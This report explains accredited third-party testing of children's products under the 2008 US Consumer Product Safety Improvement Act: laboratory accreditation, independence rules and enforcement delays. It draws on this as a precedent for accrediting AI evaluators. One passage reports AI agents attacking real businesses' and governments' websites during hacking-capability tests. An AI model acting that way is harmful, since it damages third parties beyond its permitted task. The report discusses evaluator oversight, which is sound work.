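# Accredited Testing Laboratories under the US Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act as a Precedent for Accrediting AI Evaluators

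## What is accredited third-party testing, and why did Congress require it for children's products?

In accredited third-party testing, a laboratory that the manufacturer does not own or control tests samples of a product against a safety rule before the product goes on sale. An authorized body must already have found the laboratory competent to run that test. In the *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008* (CPSIA), the U.S. Congress made such testing compulsory for toys, cribs, pacifiers, children's jewelry and other children's products subject to a federal safety rule. The Act calls an independent testing laboratory a "third party conformity assessment body".

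The agency in charge is the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which Congress created in 1972. It oversees about 15,000 categories of consumer products, but not food, drugs, cars or firearms, which fall mostly to other agencies.

### The recalls of 2007

Congress meant the CPSC to be small. The agency relied on firms to report their own unsafe products, as the law required, rather than on thousands of inspectors. In *Consumer Product Safety Commission*, a briefing for Congress, Mulock (2008) judged that this approach had worked reasonably well for goods made in the United States but doubted that it could work for goods made in China, where regulation was weak and corruption common. By 2006 China made 86 percent of the toys that Americans bought, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 110-501*, which accompanied the bill that became the CPSIA.

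The CPSC shrank while imports grew. Its staff peaked at 978 in 1980, and by fiscal year 2007 it had 420 positions and a budget of about $62 million. The law provided for five commissioners, but Congress had funded only three for two decades, and one of those three resigned in July 2006. The CPSC had no quorum from January to August 2007, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Consumer Product Safety Commission Reform Act of 2007* (2008), so it could not vote on new rules or civil penalties.

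Between June and September 2007, the CPSC recalled more than four million toys and pieces of children's jewelry because they contained too much lead. They included Thomas the Tank Engine wooden trains and several Mattel toys, such as Barbie accessories and Dora the Explorer figures. Lead accumulates in a child's body and harms the developing brain. Parents cannot see lead in paint or detect the damage without medical tests. Children's jewelry had an even worse record, with more than 50 recalls over several years covering more than 170 million items. In the worst case, a four-year-old from Minnesota died of lead poisoning three days after swallowing a charm that was 99 percent lead and had come free with a pair of shoes.

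But roughly half the toys in that summer's recalls had design defects that no lead test would have caught, such as powerful magnets that could come loose. The U.S. House of Representatives' report attributed these defects to the American companies that designed or imported the toys, not to the Chinese factories.

The painted toys are the more telling case because they broke an existing federal rule, which limited lead in paint to 600 parts per million. There was no federal limit for lead in the metal or plastic underneath, only a CPSC enforcement guideline for metal jewelry that did not have the force of law. No one had checked the painted toys against the paint limit before they reached the shops. Checking was haphazard even after the toys went on sale, and the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation observed that press attention, not CPSC investigation, had prompted many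 of the recalls.

Witnesses before the House agreed that giving the CPSC more money mattered most, and Congress did raise its budget by 28 percent, to $80 million for 2008. But a larger CPSC would still have faced an enormous volume of imports. In November 2007, a working group of senior officials under President George W. Bush had concluded that the United States could not ensure safety through inspections alone, and had recommended, among other things, a stronger certification process. Compulsory third-party testing fits that reasoning because firms pay for the checks, which take place before the government sees the goods.

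Consumer groups had pressed for a stronger CPSC for decades and, in Mulock's account, had made little headway until the recalls. After that the bill moved fast. The House passed its first version 407 to 0 in December 2007. Lee (2008), in *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008*, gives the final votes as 424 to 1 in the House on July 30, 2008, and 89 to 3 in the Senate the next day. Bush signed the bill on August 14. Manufacturers large and small protested that the deadlines were too short, and the Bush administration had objected to parts of the earlier bills, including a power for state attorneys general to enforce safety standards. Grossman (2008), in *Consumer Product Safety Bill May Need a Recall*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, described Congress as acting in a crisis atmosphere, under pressure to "do something". The criticism was fair about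 the pace, at least, since the finished Act gave the CPSC 30 days to publish its first set of requirements for laboratories.

### Rule, accreditation, test, certificate

Under the CPSIA, a legal toy requires four separate acts, performed by different parties. Certification is one of them, and it is distinct from laboratory testing and government approval, although everyday speech might use "certified" for either.

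| Act | Who does it | For lead in a toy's paint |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the safety rule | Congress or the CPSC | Paint may contain at most 0.009 percent lead |
| Accrediting the laboratory | An accreditation organization that the CPSC designates, or the CPSC itself | This laboratory is competent to measure lead in paint |
| Testing the product | The accredited laboratory | These samples contain this much lead |
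| Certifying the product | The manufacturer, the importer or the company whose brand the toy carries | This toy complies with the lead paint rule |

The testing requirement applies only where there is a mandatory safety rule, and often there isn't one. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018) explains that for most consumer products the CPSC must by law defer to voluntary standards, which industry mostly drafts. In 2007 magnets in toys came under voluntary standards, so a testing requirement alone would not have covered them. In the Act that required testing, Congress therefore also ordered the CPSC to turn existing voluntary standards, including one for toys, into mandatory rules.

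Accreditation applies to the laboratory, not to any particular toy, and it is specific to a rule. A laboratory that can measure lead in paint may not be able to test a crib, so Congress told the CPSC to publish separate accreditation requirements for separate rules. The CPSC must then recognize a laboratory's accreditation, a step known as CPSC acceptance, before the laboratory's results can support a certificate.

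Certification, the last act, is the one people most often assign to the wrong party. The laboratory only supplies test results. According to CPSC's *FAQs* on certification, the manufacturer, importer or brand owner issues the certificate, and so puts its own name to the claim that the product is legal. Congress also wrote into the Act that testing and certification do not exempt a product from meeting the rules, so a certified toy with too much lead in its paint is still illegal.

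### A painted train, from factory to port

Suppose an American company orders red wooden trains from a factory in China. US product safety law counts an importer as a manufacturer, so the American company has a manufacturer's duties even though the factory made and painted the trains.

The company first works out which rules apply to the train. The rule on lead in paint is one, and the small parts rule may be another if the train could shed pieces small enough for a young child to choke on. For each rule, the company needs a laboratory that the CPSC has accepted for that rule. CPSC's *Third Party Testing* page points to a public list of the rules and the laboratories accepted for each.

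Next the company sends the laboratory enough trains to test, or samples that are identical to the trains "in all material respects". The laboratory measures the lead in the red paint. Today's limit is 90 parts per million (0.009 percent). The CPSIA lowered it from 600 parts per million, effective August 2009, so paint that was legal on a train in the summer of the recalls could fail the test now.

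If the paint passes, the company writes a children's product certificate, which must be in English. The certificate names the company, the laboratory and each rule that the train meets. It also gives the dates and places of manufacture and testing, and contact details for the person who keeps the test records. One certificate can cover several rules. The certificate accompanies the shipment, and the company gives copies to its distributors and retailers, and to the CPSC on request. Since July 8, 2026, importers have also had to file certificates electronically, according to AHFA's *Regulatory Compliance*, a furniture trade association's guide for its members.

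In *New Actions to Strengthen Oversight of Imported Products* (2009), the CPSC described to Congress how the certificate changes its work at ports. Under the old procedure, staff who had doubts about a shipment of toys had to obtain samples and test them against every applicable rule. Customs officers could draw the samples, but the CPSC was short of the staff and laboratory time needed to test them. Under the new procedure, staff can refuse a shipment without testing it if it lacks a proper certificate.

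The power to refuse imports was not entirely new, as Lee lists failure to meet certification requirements among the older grounds for refusal. But hardly anyone had to certify a toy. Before 2008, certification was required only for standards that the CPSC had adopted under the Consumer Product Safety Act. The lead paint rule was legally a ban rather than a standard, and the small parts rule came from a different statute, so neither required a certificate. A red train that arrived in 2007 with far too much lead in its paint was illegal, but it could still have all the required paperwork.

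A certificate is only a company's statement. An officer who finds one in order knows that the company claims a laboratory passed some samples, and that the laboratory can be traced. The CPSC can also take its own samples, but in 2009 the Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Agriculture each had more staff at the ports than the CPSC had in total. For most shipments, regulators therefore have to rely on the laboratory's honesty and skill, as they once relied, at least in theory, on government testing.

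### The general certificate and the children's certificate

Congress required outside laboratory testing for only some products. The CPSIA created two kinds of certificate, both still in the U.S. Code's *Product certification and labeling* section. With either kind, the company issues the certificate and must name the rules that the product meets, but the two kinds are based on different evidence.

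A general certificate may rest on "a test of each product or upon a reasonable testing program". The manufacturer can run those tests in its own factory with its own staff. This certificate covers regulated products for general use. A children's product certificate has to rest on tests by an accredited laboratory, and it covers products designed or intended primarily for children aged 12 or younger. (The Act does let a manufacturer's own laboratory qualify in some cases, if the CPSC finds that safeguards protect its results from the owner.)

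The lead paint rule covers furniture as well as toys, but who must test the paint depends on whether the product is for children. A company that sells a painted bed for adults can test the paint itself and issue a general certificate. If it uses the same paint on a children's bunk bed, it must have an outside laboratory test for lead against the same limit. The paint is no more toxic on the bunk bed, but Congress trusted manufacturers' own assurances less for children's products and was willing to make companies pay for independent testing.

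The two duties also took effect on different schedules. The general duty began 90 days after the Act became law. The children's duty required accredited laboratories to exist first, so Congress phased it in rule by rule, tying each stage to the CPSC's publication of the laboratory requirements for that rule.

### The same question about AI evaluators

An external AI evaluator is an organization outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models or checks its safety practices. Such organizations have existed for some years, but lawmakers began to write rules for them in 2026. CalMatters reporter Khari Johnson described the shift in Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). During tests of their hacking ability that year, AI agents attacked the websites of real businesses and governments. The heads of leading AI companies then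 committed to independent third-party evaluations. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law on standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and another that creates a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts whether the state should require evaluators to work inside the companies that build the most powerful systems, and whether it should define an adequate audit.

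When a law relies on evaluators, someone has to decide who qualifies as one. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter that September supporting standards for independent evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on both laws, worries about the contracts evaluators sign with the companies whose systems they examine. She has heard from some evaluators who choose their words carefully because "we want them to let us back in".

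Toy laboratories have the same conflict of interest, since the toy company chooses and pays the laboratory. Their job is easier, however, because they can measure lead in paint against a legal limit, whereas an AI evaluator may have to judge a general-purpose system with no agreed pass mark. The CPSIA is useful to people writing AI rules mainly because Congress had to settle, in law and against a deadline, what a private tester must prove before the government will rely on its results.

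## How does a laboratory become accredited, and how is it kept independent?

A laboratory needs both accreditation and CPSC acceptance. These come from different organizations, although Congress did not require that. The U.S. Code lets the CPSC either accredit laboratories itself or designate an independent accreditation organization to do it. The CPSC chose to rely on outside organizations. Its officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that running their own system would have required significant staff and funding (*Opportunities to Strengthen Oversight of Toxic Substances in Children's Products*, GAO 2026). This explanation is plausible because the CPSC is a small agency.

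### The standard and the accreditation bodies

Accreditation bodies assess laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. According to CPSC's *Lab Accreditation* page, assessors both confirm that a laboratory can competently carry out particular test methods and examine its management and organization, which must keep commercial, financial and other pressures from harming the quality of the work. The standard therefore already included a general requirement of independence when Congress wrote the CPSIA, and that requirement applies to every laboratory, whoever owns it.

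The CPSC also relies on others to check the accreditation bodies. It accepts accreditations from any body that has signed the mutual recognition arrangement of the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). Signatories have undergone peer review and agree to accept test data from laboratories accredited by other signatories. A2LA, an American accreditation body, also meets ISO/IEC 17011, a separate international standard for accreditors, as Glancey (2025) explains in *Keeping Consumers Safe Through CPSC Accreditation Requirements*.

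The arrangement suits the toy trade because it relies so heavily on imports. In fiscal year 2024, imports made up 98 percent of the dolls, toys and games sold in the United States, and 83 percent of those imports came from China. A laboratory in Guangdong can get its accreditation from any signatory, and the CPSC accepts the certificate just as it would one from A2LA. But the CPSC therefore depends on organizations it does not supervise. When it withdrew its acceptance of four Chinese laboratories in January 2026, it complained of "structural weaknesses in the global laboratory accreditation system".

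Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026), a new organization that combines ILAC with a sister body, took over that system on January 1, 2026, when it launched its own recognition arrangement. UKAS, a British accreditation body, has told its customers that existing accreditations will stay recognized during the changeover. In February 2026 the CPSC's regulation still named the ILAC arrangement, so the agency will presumably have to amend it.

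### From assessment to the public list

If a laboratory near the factory wants to test the paint on the red wooden trains, it must follow the rules in part 1112 of title 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations, starting with the section *What are the types of third party conformity assessment bodies?*

The laboratory first needs the right test on its statement of scope, the document that lists what its accreditation covers. For lead in paint, "lead testing" would be too vague, and the scope must name at least one of three methods. Two are versions of the CPSC's own laboratory procedure, and the third is an x-ray method from ASTM International, which develops industry standards. Where the CPSC has specified methods, a laboratory may not substitute another.

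The CPSC is strict about methods because two instruments that both detect lead may not measure the same quantity. In its responses to comments on the final rule for laboratories, CPSC (2013) refused to allow other x-ray devices for paint, although one commenter argued that handheld instruments had improved. The legal limit for lead is a percentage of the paint's weight, but handheld devices traditionally reported micrograms of lead per square centimeter of surface. Converting that figure into a percentage requires the paint's density and thickness, which testers generally do not know. A thin coat with a high concentration of lead could give the same reading as a thick coat with a low concentration.

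Once accredited, the laboratory applies to the CPSC online, in English. It submits its accreditation certificate, statement of scope and Form 223, a registration form on which it attests to the facts about its ownership. Two CPSC reviewers check these documents independently of each other. Part 1112 does not require the CPSC to visit a laboratory before accepting it. If the CPSC tells the laboratory that something is missing, the laboratory has 30 days to supply it, or the CPSC may deny the application.

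GAO examined 34 applications and found that reviewers had compared the scope each laboratory claimed with the information on its accreditation body's website. The CPSC had approved 25 of the applications but had accreditation documents on file for only 20 of those. Officials attributed four of the five missing sets of documents to the limits of an earlier data system, and the fifth application only changed an address.

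Acceptance, like accreditation, is specific to a rule or test method, so a laboratory accepted for lead in paint must apply again before it can issue results on small parts. Part 1112 lists more than 50 rules and test methods for which a laboratory can seek acceptance, and it divides the toy standard alone into 37 provisions, including ones for magnets, pompoms and yo-yos on elastic tethers. A laboratory may subcontract a test only to another laboratory that the CPSC has accepted for that test.

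The CPSC then adds the laboratory and its scope to a public list, which the statute requires the agency to keep up to date. The laboratory must keep records of each test for at least five years and produce them when the CPSC asks.

Congress also made periodic audits a condition of staying accredited, and the CPSC set out how they work in a rule published in the Federal Register in May 2012. The CPSC's part is hardly an audit. At least every two years, the laboratory resubmits Form 223 with its current certificate and scope, which the CPSC estimated in 2019 takes one hour. GAO calls this a renewal application. The accreditation body examines the laboratory more closely, reassessing its independence and technical expertise at least every five years.

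### How the CPSC wrote its first requirements in weeks

The CPSC publishes its accreditation requirements for each safety rule in a notice of requirements. Testing becomes mandatory for products made more than 90 days after the notice is published. The first notice, on lead in paint, was due within 30 days of the Act's passage into law. By early December 2008, less than four months after enactment, CPSC staff had also prepared requirements for cribs, pacifiers, small parts and children's metal jewelry, according to the documents listed on CPSC's *Third Party Testing Laboratory Accreditation* page from 2009.

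The statute made this pace possible. Congress allowed the CPSC to draw on accreditation standards independent organizations already used, provided its requirements incorporated the most current science and techniques. For three years, Congress also exempted the accreditation requirements from the usual public comment procedure, so the CPSC could publish a notice that took effect the same day and ask for comments afterwards.

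In October 2009, the CPSC published its accreditation requirements for testing total lead in children's products, in a notice in the Federal Register (2009) that contains very little new law. A laboratory needed ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation from an ILAC signatory, with a scope that included one or both of two CPSC methods for measuring lead, one for metal and one for other materials. The notice also repeated the statute's conditions for laboratories owned by governments, added a training requirement for those owned by manufacturers, and gave instructions for applying. Most of the text could have been used for any other safety rule by changing the test methods. When the CPSC turned its requirements into a regulation in 2013, it described them as largely the same as those it had used since August 2008.

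Some laboratories also already held the accreditation. The 2009 notice let manufacturers rely on certain tests done before its publication, going back to December 2008 for metal products. At the time of the test, the laboratory had to hold ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation from an ILAC member, with the required test method in its scope. The CPSC could not have allowed this under a new accreditation system, because no laboratory would have been accredited when those tests were done.

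ISO/IEC 17025 is a general standard and does not explain how to test a bracelet for lead, so the CPSC had to write its own procedure for lead in children's metal products. It issued the procedure on December 4, 2008, one day before the date on the staff's briefing about accreditation for metal jewelry.

The CPSC also does not control when the standard it borrowed changes. The International Organization for Standardization published a new edition of ISO/IEC 17025 in December 2017, but the CPSC's regulation cited the 2005 edition until the agency amended it in April 2021. In the meantime, the CPSC accepted accreditation to either edition.

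### Independent, firewalled and government laboratories

Congress allowed independent laboratories, manufacturers' own laboratories with safeguards (which it called "firewalled"), and government-owned laboratories. All three classes must hold the same ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation.

| Class | Owner | Conditions beyond accreditation | Who decides | Number in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Neither a government nor a manufacturer whose products it tests | None | CPSC staff | 606 |
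| Firewalled | A manufacturer whose products it tests | Protection at least equal to an independent laboratory's, and procedures against undue influence | The commissioners, by vote | 37 |
| Government | A government, in whole or in part | Five conditions on undue influence and fair competition | CPSC staff, after review by a committee and the agency's lawyers | 59 |

These figures, which GAO took from the CPSC's website, add up to 702 laboratories. In 2010 the CPSC put the total at nearly 250 and had just accepted its eleventh firewalled laboratory.

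For this purpose, the threshold for a manufacturer to "own" a laboratory is a 10 percent stake, including stakes held through other companies. An indirect stake is the product of the percentages along the chain of ownership. If a toy company owns 40 percent of a holding company, and the holding company owns 30 percent of a laboratory, the toy company's stake in the laboratory is 12 percent (0.40 × 0.30), which is above the threshold. A laboratory also fails the test of independence if it shares a parent company with the manufacturer, or if the manufacturer has the power to appoint any member of its board, hire or dismiss its staff, or set their pay, even if the manufacturer never uses that power. These tests are stricter than the CPSC's first version in 2009, which applied the 10 percent threshold but put off the question of common parent companies.

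A laboratory with such an owner needs firewalled status only if it will test its owner's products for certification. To grant that status, the commissioners must find that using the laboratory would protect consumers at least as well as using an independent one. They must also find that the laboratory has procedures to protect its results from the owner's influence, to notify the CPSC immediately of any attempt to hide or influence results, and to let people report undue influence to the agency confidentially.

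As evidence, the applicant submits its written policies, its annual staff training materials, a signed list of those who attended the training, organizational charts, and the name of everyone in the laboratory who reports to someone outside it. These documents are fairly good evidence of the laboratory's procedures but weaker evidence that consumers will be equally safe, and part 1112 does not explain how the CPSC should measure that. CPSC staff do now look for links between the laboratory and products that broke the rules, and a committee considers their analysis before making a recommendation to the commissioners.

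In 2010 the CPSC's commissioners voted five to none to accept four firewalled laboratories. Two of them belonged to Mattel, whose toys had been among those recalled in 2007. From August 2025 the CPSC had only one commissioner, its acting chairman, to make such decisions.

The threshold for government ownership is lower still, at 1 percent. Any direct government funding other than fees for work also counts, as does a single government employee among the managers or technical staff. The statute's five conditions reflect a worry that does not arise with a toy company's laboratory, which is that a government can tilt the whole market:

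- Manufacturers must, as far as practicable, be free to choose a laboratory that their own government does not own.
- No one else, including another government agency, may have undue influence over the results.
- The laboratory may not receive better treatment than accredited competitors in the same country.
- Other authorities may not give its results more weight than theirs.
- The laboratory may not use undue influence over other authorities, for instance on which products they allow onto the market.

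The third condition would exclude, for example, a state laboratory with the sole right to perform tests that exporters need. To show that it qualifies, the laboratory answers a questionnaire, and the government body behind it answers another. The laboratory must display a memorandum against undue influence where staff can see it, and a senior officer must attest that the conditions hold. If the same government also owns factories, the laboratory must also have firewalled status before it tests their products for the American market.

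Much of this rests on what laboratories and governments report about themselves. In January 2026, the CPSC wrote that it could not reasonably rely on self-attestation or paperwork alone in countries without the rule of law. GAO also found that the CPSC checks records of past violations when it reviews firewalled laboratories, but not when it reviews independent or government laboratories, which make up about 95 percent of the list. Officials said the main reason was limited resources. GAO recommended that the CPSC check these records for independent and government laboratories too, and the CPSC agreed.

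### Suspension and withdrawal

The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) defines undue influence as commercial, financial or other pressure from a manufacturer, government or other interested party that compromises the integrity of a laboratory's tests or results. The duty to report such pressure depends on the class of laboratory. A firewalled laboratory must have a policy of reporting it to the CPSC immediately. Staff at a government laboratory must tell a supervisor or another designated official. An independent laboratory does not have to file a reporting policy with its application, but anyone, including its employees, can send the CPSC an allegation and ask for confidentiality.

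The CPSC can suspend its acceptance of a laboratory that fails to cooperate with an investigation, for example by ignoring requests or giving evasive answers. The suspension ends when the laboratory cooperates, unless the CPSC withdraws its acceptance. The CPSC can withdraw acceptance for undue influence, for other interference with the integrity of testing, or for violating part 1112. Either action can cover some or all of the rules in the laboratory's scope, and affects only the CPSC's acceptance, not the accreditation, which belongs to the accreditation body.

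Under the Code of Federal Regulations section *What are the possible adverse actions the CPSC may take* (2013), the laboratory has several chances to defend itself. The CPSC first notifies it of the investigation. If the CPSC finds grounds for action, it sends a second notice with its findings and proposed penalty, and the laboratory generally has 30 days to reply. The laboratory may continue testing toys throughout.

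Before withdrawing acceptance, the CPSC must consider how serious the failure was: whether it caused injury, death or a risk of either, whether it was isolated or part of a pattern, and whether and when the laboratory began to correct it. Withdrawal takes effect only through a final notice, after which the laboratory has another 30 days to appeal to the CPSC's executive director, who normally has 60 days to decide. For a firewalled laboratory, the commissioners decide whether to withdraw acceptance and also receive any appeal.

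In an emergency, the CPSC can withdraw its acceptance of a laboratory immediately, for as long as an investigation lasts, and the laboratory then generally has seven days to respond instead of 30. The agency needs credible evidence that someone has compromised the tests, and the tests must concern a product that would be imminently hazardous if it did not comply with the rules. The CPSC list of inactive laboratories includes one such withdrawal, of a laboratory in Shenzhen, on January 8, 2026.

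These formal powers are considerable, but the CPSC can use them only after it learns of a problem. From 2014 through August 2025, it opened 21 investigations of laboratories, 19 of which began with information from outside parties rather than the agency's own analysis.

### Who chooses and pays

The manufacturer or importer picks its laboratory from the CPSC's list and pays for the tests. The laboratory is in turn a customer of its accreditation body. One such body, A2LA, invites laboratories to request a quote on its website.

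The ownership tests cover shares, parent companies, board seats and control over staff, but not where a laboratory's income comes from. A laboratory that earned nearly all its revenue from one toy company would still count as independent, provided that the company had no stake in it and no control over it. The rule for government laboratories explicitly excludes "fee for work" from the kinds of funding that matter. Protection against pressure from a valuable customer therefore depends on the general safeguards in ISO/IEC 17025 and on the laboratory's fear of losing its place on the list. But the customer can threaten to take its next order to any other laboratory that the CPSC has accepted for the same test.

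## What was the schedule, and how far did it slip?

Congress gave the CPSC a deadline for each notice of requirements, because mandatory testing could not begin until 90 days after it published the notice. The CPSC published the first four notices within ten days of their deadlines. The later ones came months or years late, and from February 2009 the agency declined to enforce much of the testing requirement.

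### The timetable in the Act

The schedule is now in section 2063(a)(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code. The 90-day cutoff applies to the date of manufacture, so a shop could keep selling untested toys made before then for as long as its stock lasted, provided the toys met the safety limits.

The deadlines for the notices ran from August 14, 2008, the day the Act became law:

- 30 days for lead in paint
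- 60 days for cribs and pacifiers
- 90 days for small parts
- 120 days for lead in children's metal jewelry
- 210 days for baby bouncers, walkers and jumpers
- 10 months at the latest for all other children's product safety rules

The last item was by far the largest. It covered the new limits on lead content (lead anywhere in a children's product, as distinct from lead in paint) and on phthalates, which are chemicals that soften plastic. It also covered the toy standard, bicycles, bunk beds and much else. For rules that the CPSC adopts or revises a year or more after the Act, it must publish the notice at least 90 days before the rule takes effect, so that testing and the rule can start on the same day.

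The exemption from the public comment procedure ran until August 14, 2011, and also freed the CPSC from analyzing effects on small businesses, as federal agencies normally must. It covered only the accreditation schedule, not two related rules under a different subsection. The rule on auditing laboratories was due on June 14, 2009. The CPSC proposed it on August 13, 2009, two months after the final rule was due, and finished it in May 2012. The testing rule, which would cover repeat testing, sampling and undue influence, was due on November 14, 2009, and was still only a proposal in February 2011.

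The Act allows a postponement only if the CPSC determines that too few laboratories are accredited for a given rule. The CPSC may then extend the deadline for certification to that rule "by not more than 60 days", so the longest possible gap between a notice and compulsory testing is 150 days.

The Act sets no fallback date for testing to begin if a notice is late, so each day the CPSC took to publish one delayed manufacturers' duty to test by a day. If the CPSC never published a notice, testing would never become compulsory, even though Congress had ordered it.

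CPSC's *Children's Products Containing Lead; Lead Paint Rule Timetable* lists two stages of requirements for the paint on the red wooden trains. Trains made after November 12, 2008 needed a general certificate, which the company could base on its own tests, and those made after December 21, 2008 needed a test by an accredited laboratory.

### Due dates and actual dates

The due dates in the table below are counted from August 14, 2008. "Testing due" means the latest date the Act allowed for testing to start without an extension, 90 days after the deadline for the notice. Most of the actual dates come from CPSC's *Consumer Product Safety Act* (2009), a Federal Register notice that lists the six notices of requirements the agency had published by late December 2009.

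| Safety rule | Notice due | Notice published | Testing due | Testing enforced for products made after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in paint | Sept. 13, 2008 | Sept. 22, 2008 | Dec. 12, 2008 | Dec. 21, 2008 |
| Cribs and pacifiers | Oct. 13, 2008 | Oct. 22, 2008 | Jan. 11, 2009 | Jan. 20, 2009 |
| Small parts | Nov. 12, 2008 | Nov. 17, 2008 | Feb. 10, 2009 | Feb. 15, 2009 |
| Metal parts of children's metal jewelry | Dec. 12, 2008 | Dec. 22, 2008 | Mar. 12, 2009 | Mar. 23, 2009 |
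| Baby bouncers, walkers and jumpers | Mar. 12, 2009 | None by Dec. 28, 2009 | June 10, 2009 | Walkers: stay until further notice |
| Bicycle helmets, bunk beds, rattles, dive sticks | June 14, 2009 | Sept. 2, 2009 | Sept. 12, 2009 | Feb. 10, 2010 |
| Bicycles | June 14, 2009 | Sept. 2, 2009 | Sept. 12, 2009 | May 17, 2010, at the earliest |
| Lead content | June 14, 2009 | Oct. 29, 2009 | Sept. 12, 2009 | Dec. 31, 2011 |
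| All-terrain vehicles for children | June 14, 2009 | Aug. 27, 2010 | Sept. 12, 2009 | Nov. 27, 2011, at the earliest |
| Phthalates | June 14, 2009 | None by Dec. 28, 2009 | Sept. 12, 2009 | Stay until further notice |
| Toy standard | June 14, 2009 | None by Feb. 1, 2011 | Sept. 12, 2009 | May 2, 2011, at the earliest |

The first four notices were nine, nine, five and ten days late. The start of testing slipped by about the same amount, though metal jewelry slipped one more day because the CPSC set the start 91 days after the notice instead of 90.

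Even these small delays came mostly after the staff had finished their briefings. The CPSC staff briefings for the second, third and fourth notices are dated seven or eight days before the deadlines. The briefing for lead in paint was ready on September 2. The two commissioners approved that notice unanimously in a ballot that closed on September 12, one day before the Saturday deadline, according to CPSC's *Record of Commission Action* (2008). The agency's secretary dated the notice September 16, and the Federal Register printed it on September 22. So the commissioners probably decided on time and lost the nine days to signing and printing. The notice was still late because the Act required publication by the deadline, and the 90-day clock started only on publication.

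The CPSC made the first stage easier to meet by accepting some older tests, as it later did for lead content. Under the lead paint notice, CPSC's *Third Party Testing for Certain Children's Products* (2008), a company could rely on tests done as early as May 16, 2008, three months before the Act became law, if the CPSC accepted the laboratory's accreditation by November 26. A company that already used a good laboratory might not have needed new tests.

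All four stages then went ahead, and the later stays did not affect them. CPSC's *Accreditation Requirements for Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2008) limited the fourth stage, children's metal jewelry, to the metal and metal alloy parts. A plastic bead on the same bracelet was not covered until the lead content stage.

The CPSC's record was much worse after December 2008. It missed the fifth deadline, for baby bouncers, walkers and jumpers, and by the end of 2009 it had proposed a new standard for walkers but still had not published the notice. By the ten-month deadline in June 2009, it had published none of the notices that had come due since December. In late August, laboratories could still register with the CPSC only for the first four stages.

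Some later stages slipped by months rather than years. Testing of bicycle helmets, bunk beds, rattles and dive sticks (pool toys that children dive for) began about five months after the latest date the Act allowed. Bicycles were at least eight months late. The longest delays were for lead content (27 months), children's all-terrain vehicles (at least 26 months) and the toy standard (at least 19 months). Of these, the lead and toy requirements covered far more products than the rules for bunk beds or rattles did.

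### The votes to stay enforcement

A stay of enforcement is an agency's announcement that it will not enforce a legal duty for a time. The CPSC's commissioners voted several times on stays of the testing duty between early 2009 and early 2011.

| Vote | Count | What the stay covered | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2009 (notice dated February 2) | 2–0 | Most testing and certification duties that the CPSIA had added | Feb. 10, 2010 |
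| Dec. 16, 2009 | 5–0 | A new plan for everything except lead content | Various dates, or further notice |
| Dec. 17, 2009 | 4–1 | Lead content | Feb. 10, 2011 |
| January 2011 (all votes in by January 26) | 4–0, one abstention | Children's all-terrain vehicles | Nov. 27, 2011 |
| Jan. 31, 2011 | 4–1 | Lead content | Dec. 31, 2011 |

Only two commissioners, Acting Chairman Nancy Nord and Thomas Moore, were in office for the first vote. The CPSC's stay, published in the Federal Register (2009), suspended all the new testing and certification duties, with a short list of exceptions. The most important exception was testing under the first four notices. Most of the others were older or separate duties, such as the certificates that makers of lawnmowers, lighters and mattresses already had to issue before 2008.

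The stay also covered goods for adults. Since November 12, 2008, companies that made these goods had needed general certificates for many rules, and the CPSC now suspended most of those requirements too. The agency was therefore suspending a duty already in effect as well as postponing duties that had not yet begun.

The CPSC originally planned to vote on February 10, 2010, on ending the stay. By December 2009 it had five commissioners, and they settled the question early. On December 16 they unanimously set dates for most products, and the next day they decided the date for lead content by ballot. Four chose February 10, 2011, and Robert Adler voted for August 10, 2010. The published notice records only a 5–0 vote, but CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2009) shows the split.

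Under the December plan, the CPSC would enforce third-party testing of helmets, bunk beds, rattles and dive sticks made after February 10, 2010. General certificates became mandatory on the same date for several products not meant for children, including painted furniture and refrigerator door latches. The date for bicycles was May 17, 2010, and manufacturers and laboratories that needed more time had to petition the agency by April 1.

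The stay continued "until further notice" for many other categories, including phthalates, the toy standard, baby walkers, bath seats, children's sleepwear, electronic toys and durable infant products. Occupational Health & Safety's *CPSC Extends the Stay of Enforcement for Many Children's Products* (2009), a trade magazine article, reported that testing in each category would start 90 days after the CPSC published its laboratory requirements. The agency had gone back to the trigger in the Act, but without the deadlines.

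The commissioners last extended the stay for lead content on January 31, 2011, ten days before it was due to expire. Adler again cast the only vote against. The extension did not cover the metal parts of children's metal jewelry, which had been subject to testing since March 2009. In a statement attached to CPSC's *Record of Commission Action* (2011), Chairman Inez Tenenbaum wrote that she had supported the extension reluctantly and "for one final time". This time the commissioners planned no further vote, and the stay would lift automatically at the end of the year.

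### Two kinds of delay

By the end of 2009, the testing requirements for lead content and the toy standard were both under a stay, so a toy company did not have to pay for either test. The legal status of the two requirements still differed.

The CPSC published the notice the Act required for lead content on October 29, 2009, four and a half months late. The agency said in the Federal Register that the notice took effect at once but that it would not enforce the testing. Third-party testing for lead content still became a legal duty ninety days later, on January 27, 2010. After that date, a company that skipped the testing was breaking the law and was protected only by the agency's promise not to enforce it.

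Adler wrote on February 1, 2011 that the CPSC had still not issued a notice of requirements for the toy standard, and that toy companies therefore had no legal duty to have anyone verify their claims. By then the notice was more than 19 months overdue.

Because of this difference, the lead content delay could have ended sooner than the toy standard delay. The commissioners could have ended the lead content stay with a single vote, because the CPSC had already named the test methods and accepted laboratories to use them. Adler had pointed out in December 2009 that a number of accredited laboratories could already test for lead content. For the toy standard, the staff still had to write the notice and the CPSC had to publish it before the 90 days could start, with perhaps another 60 if laboratories were scarce. Even if the notice had appeared on the day Adler wrote, testing would have applied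 only to toys made after May 2, 2011.

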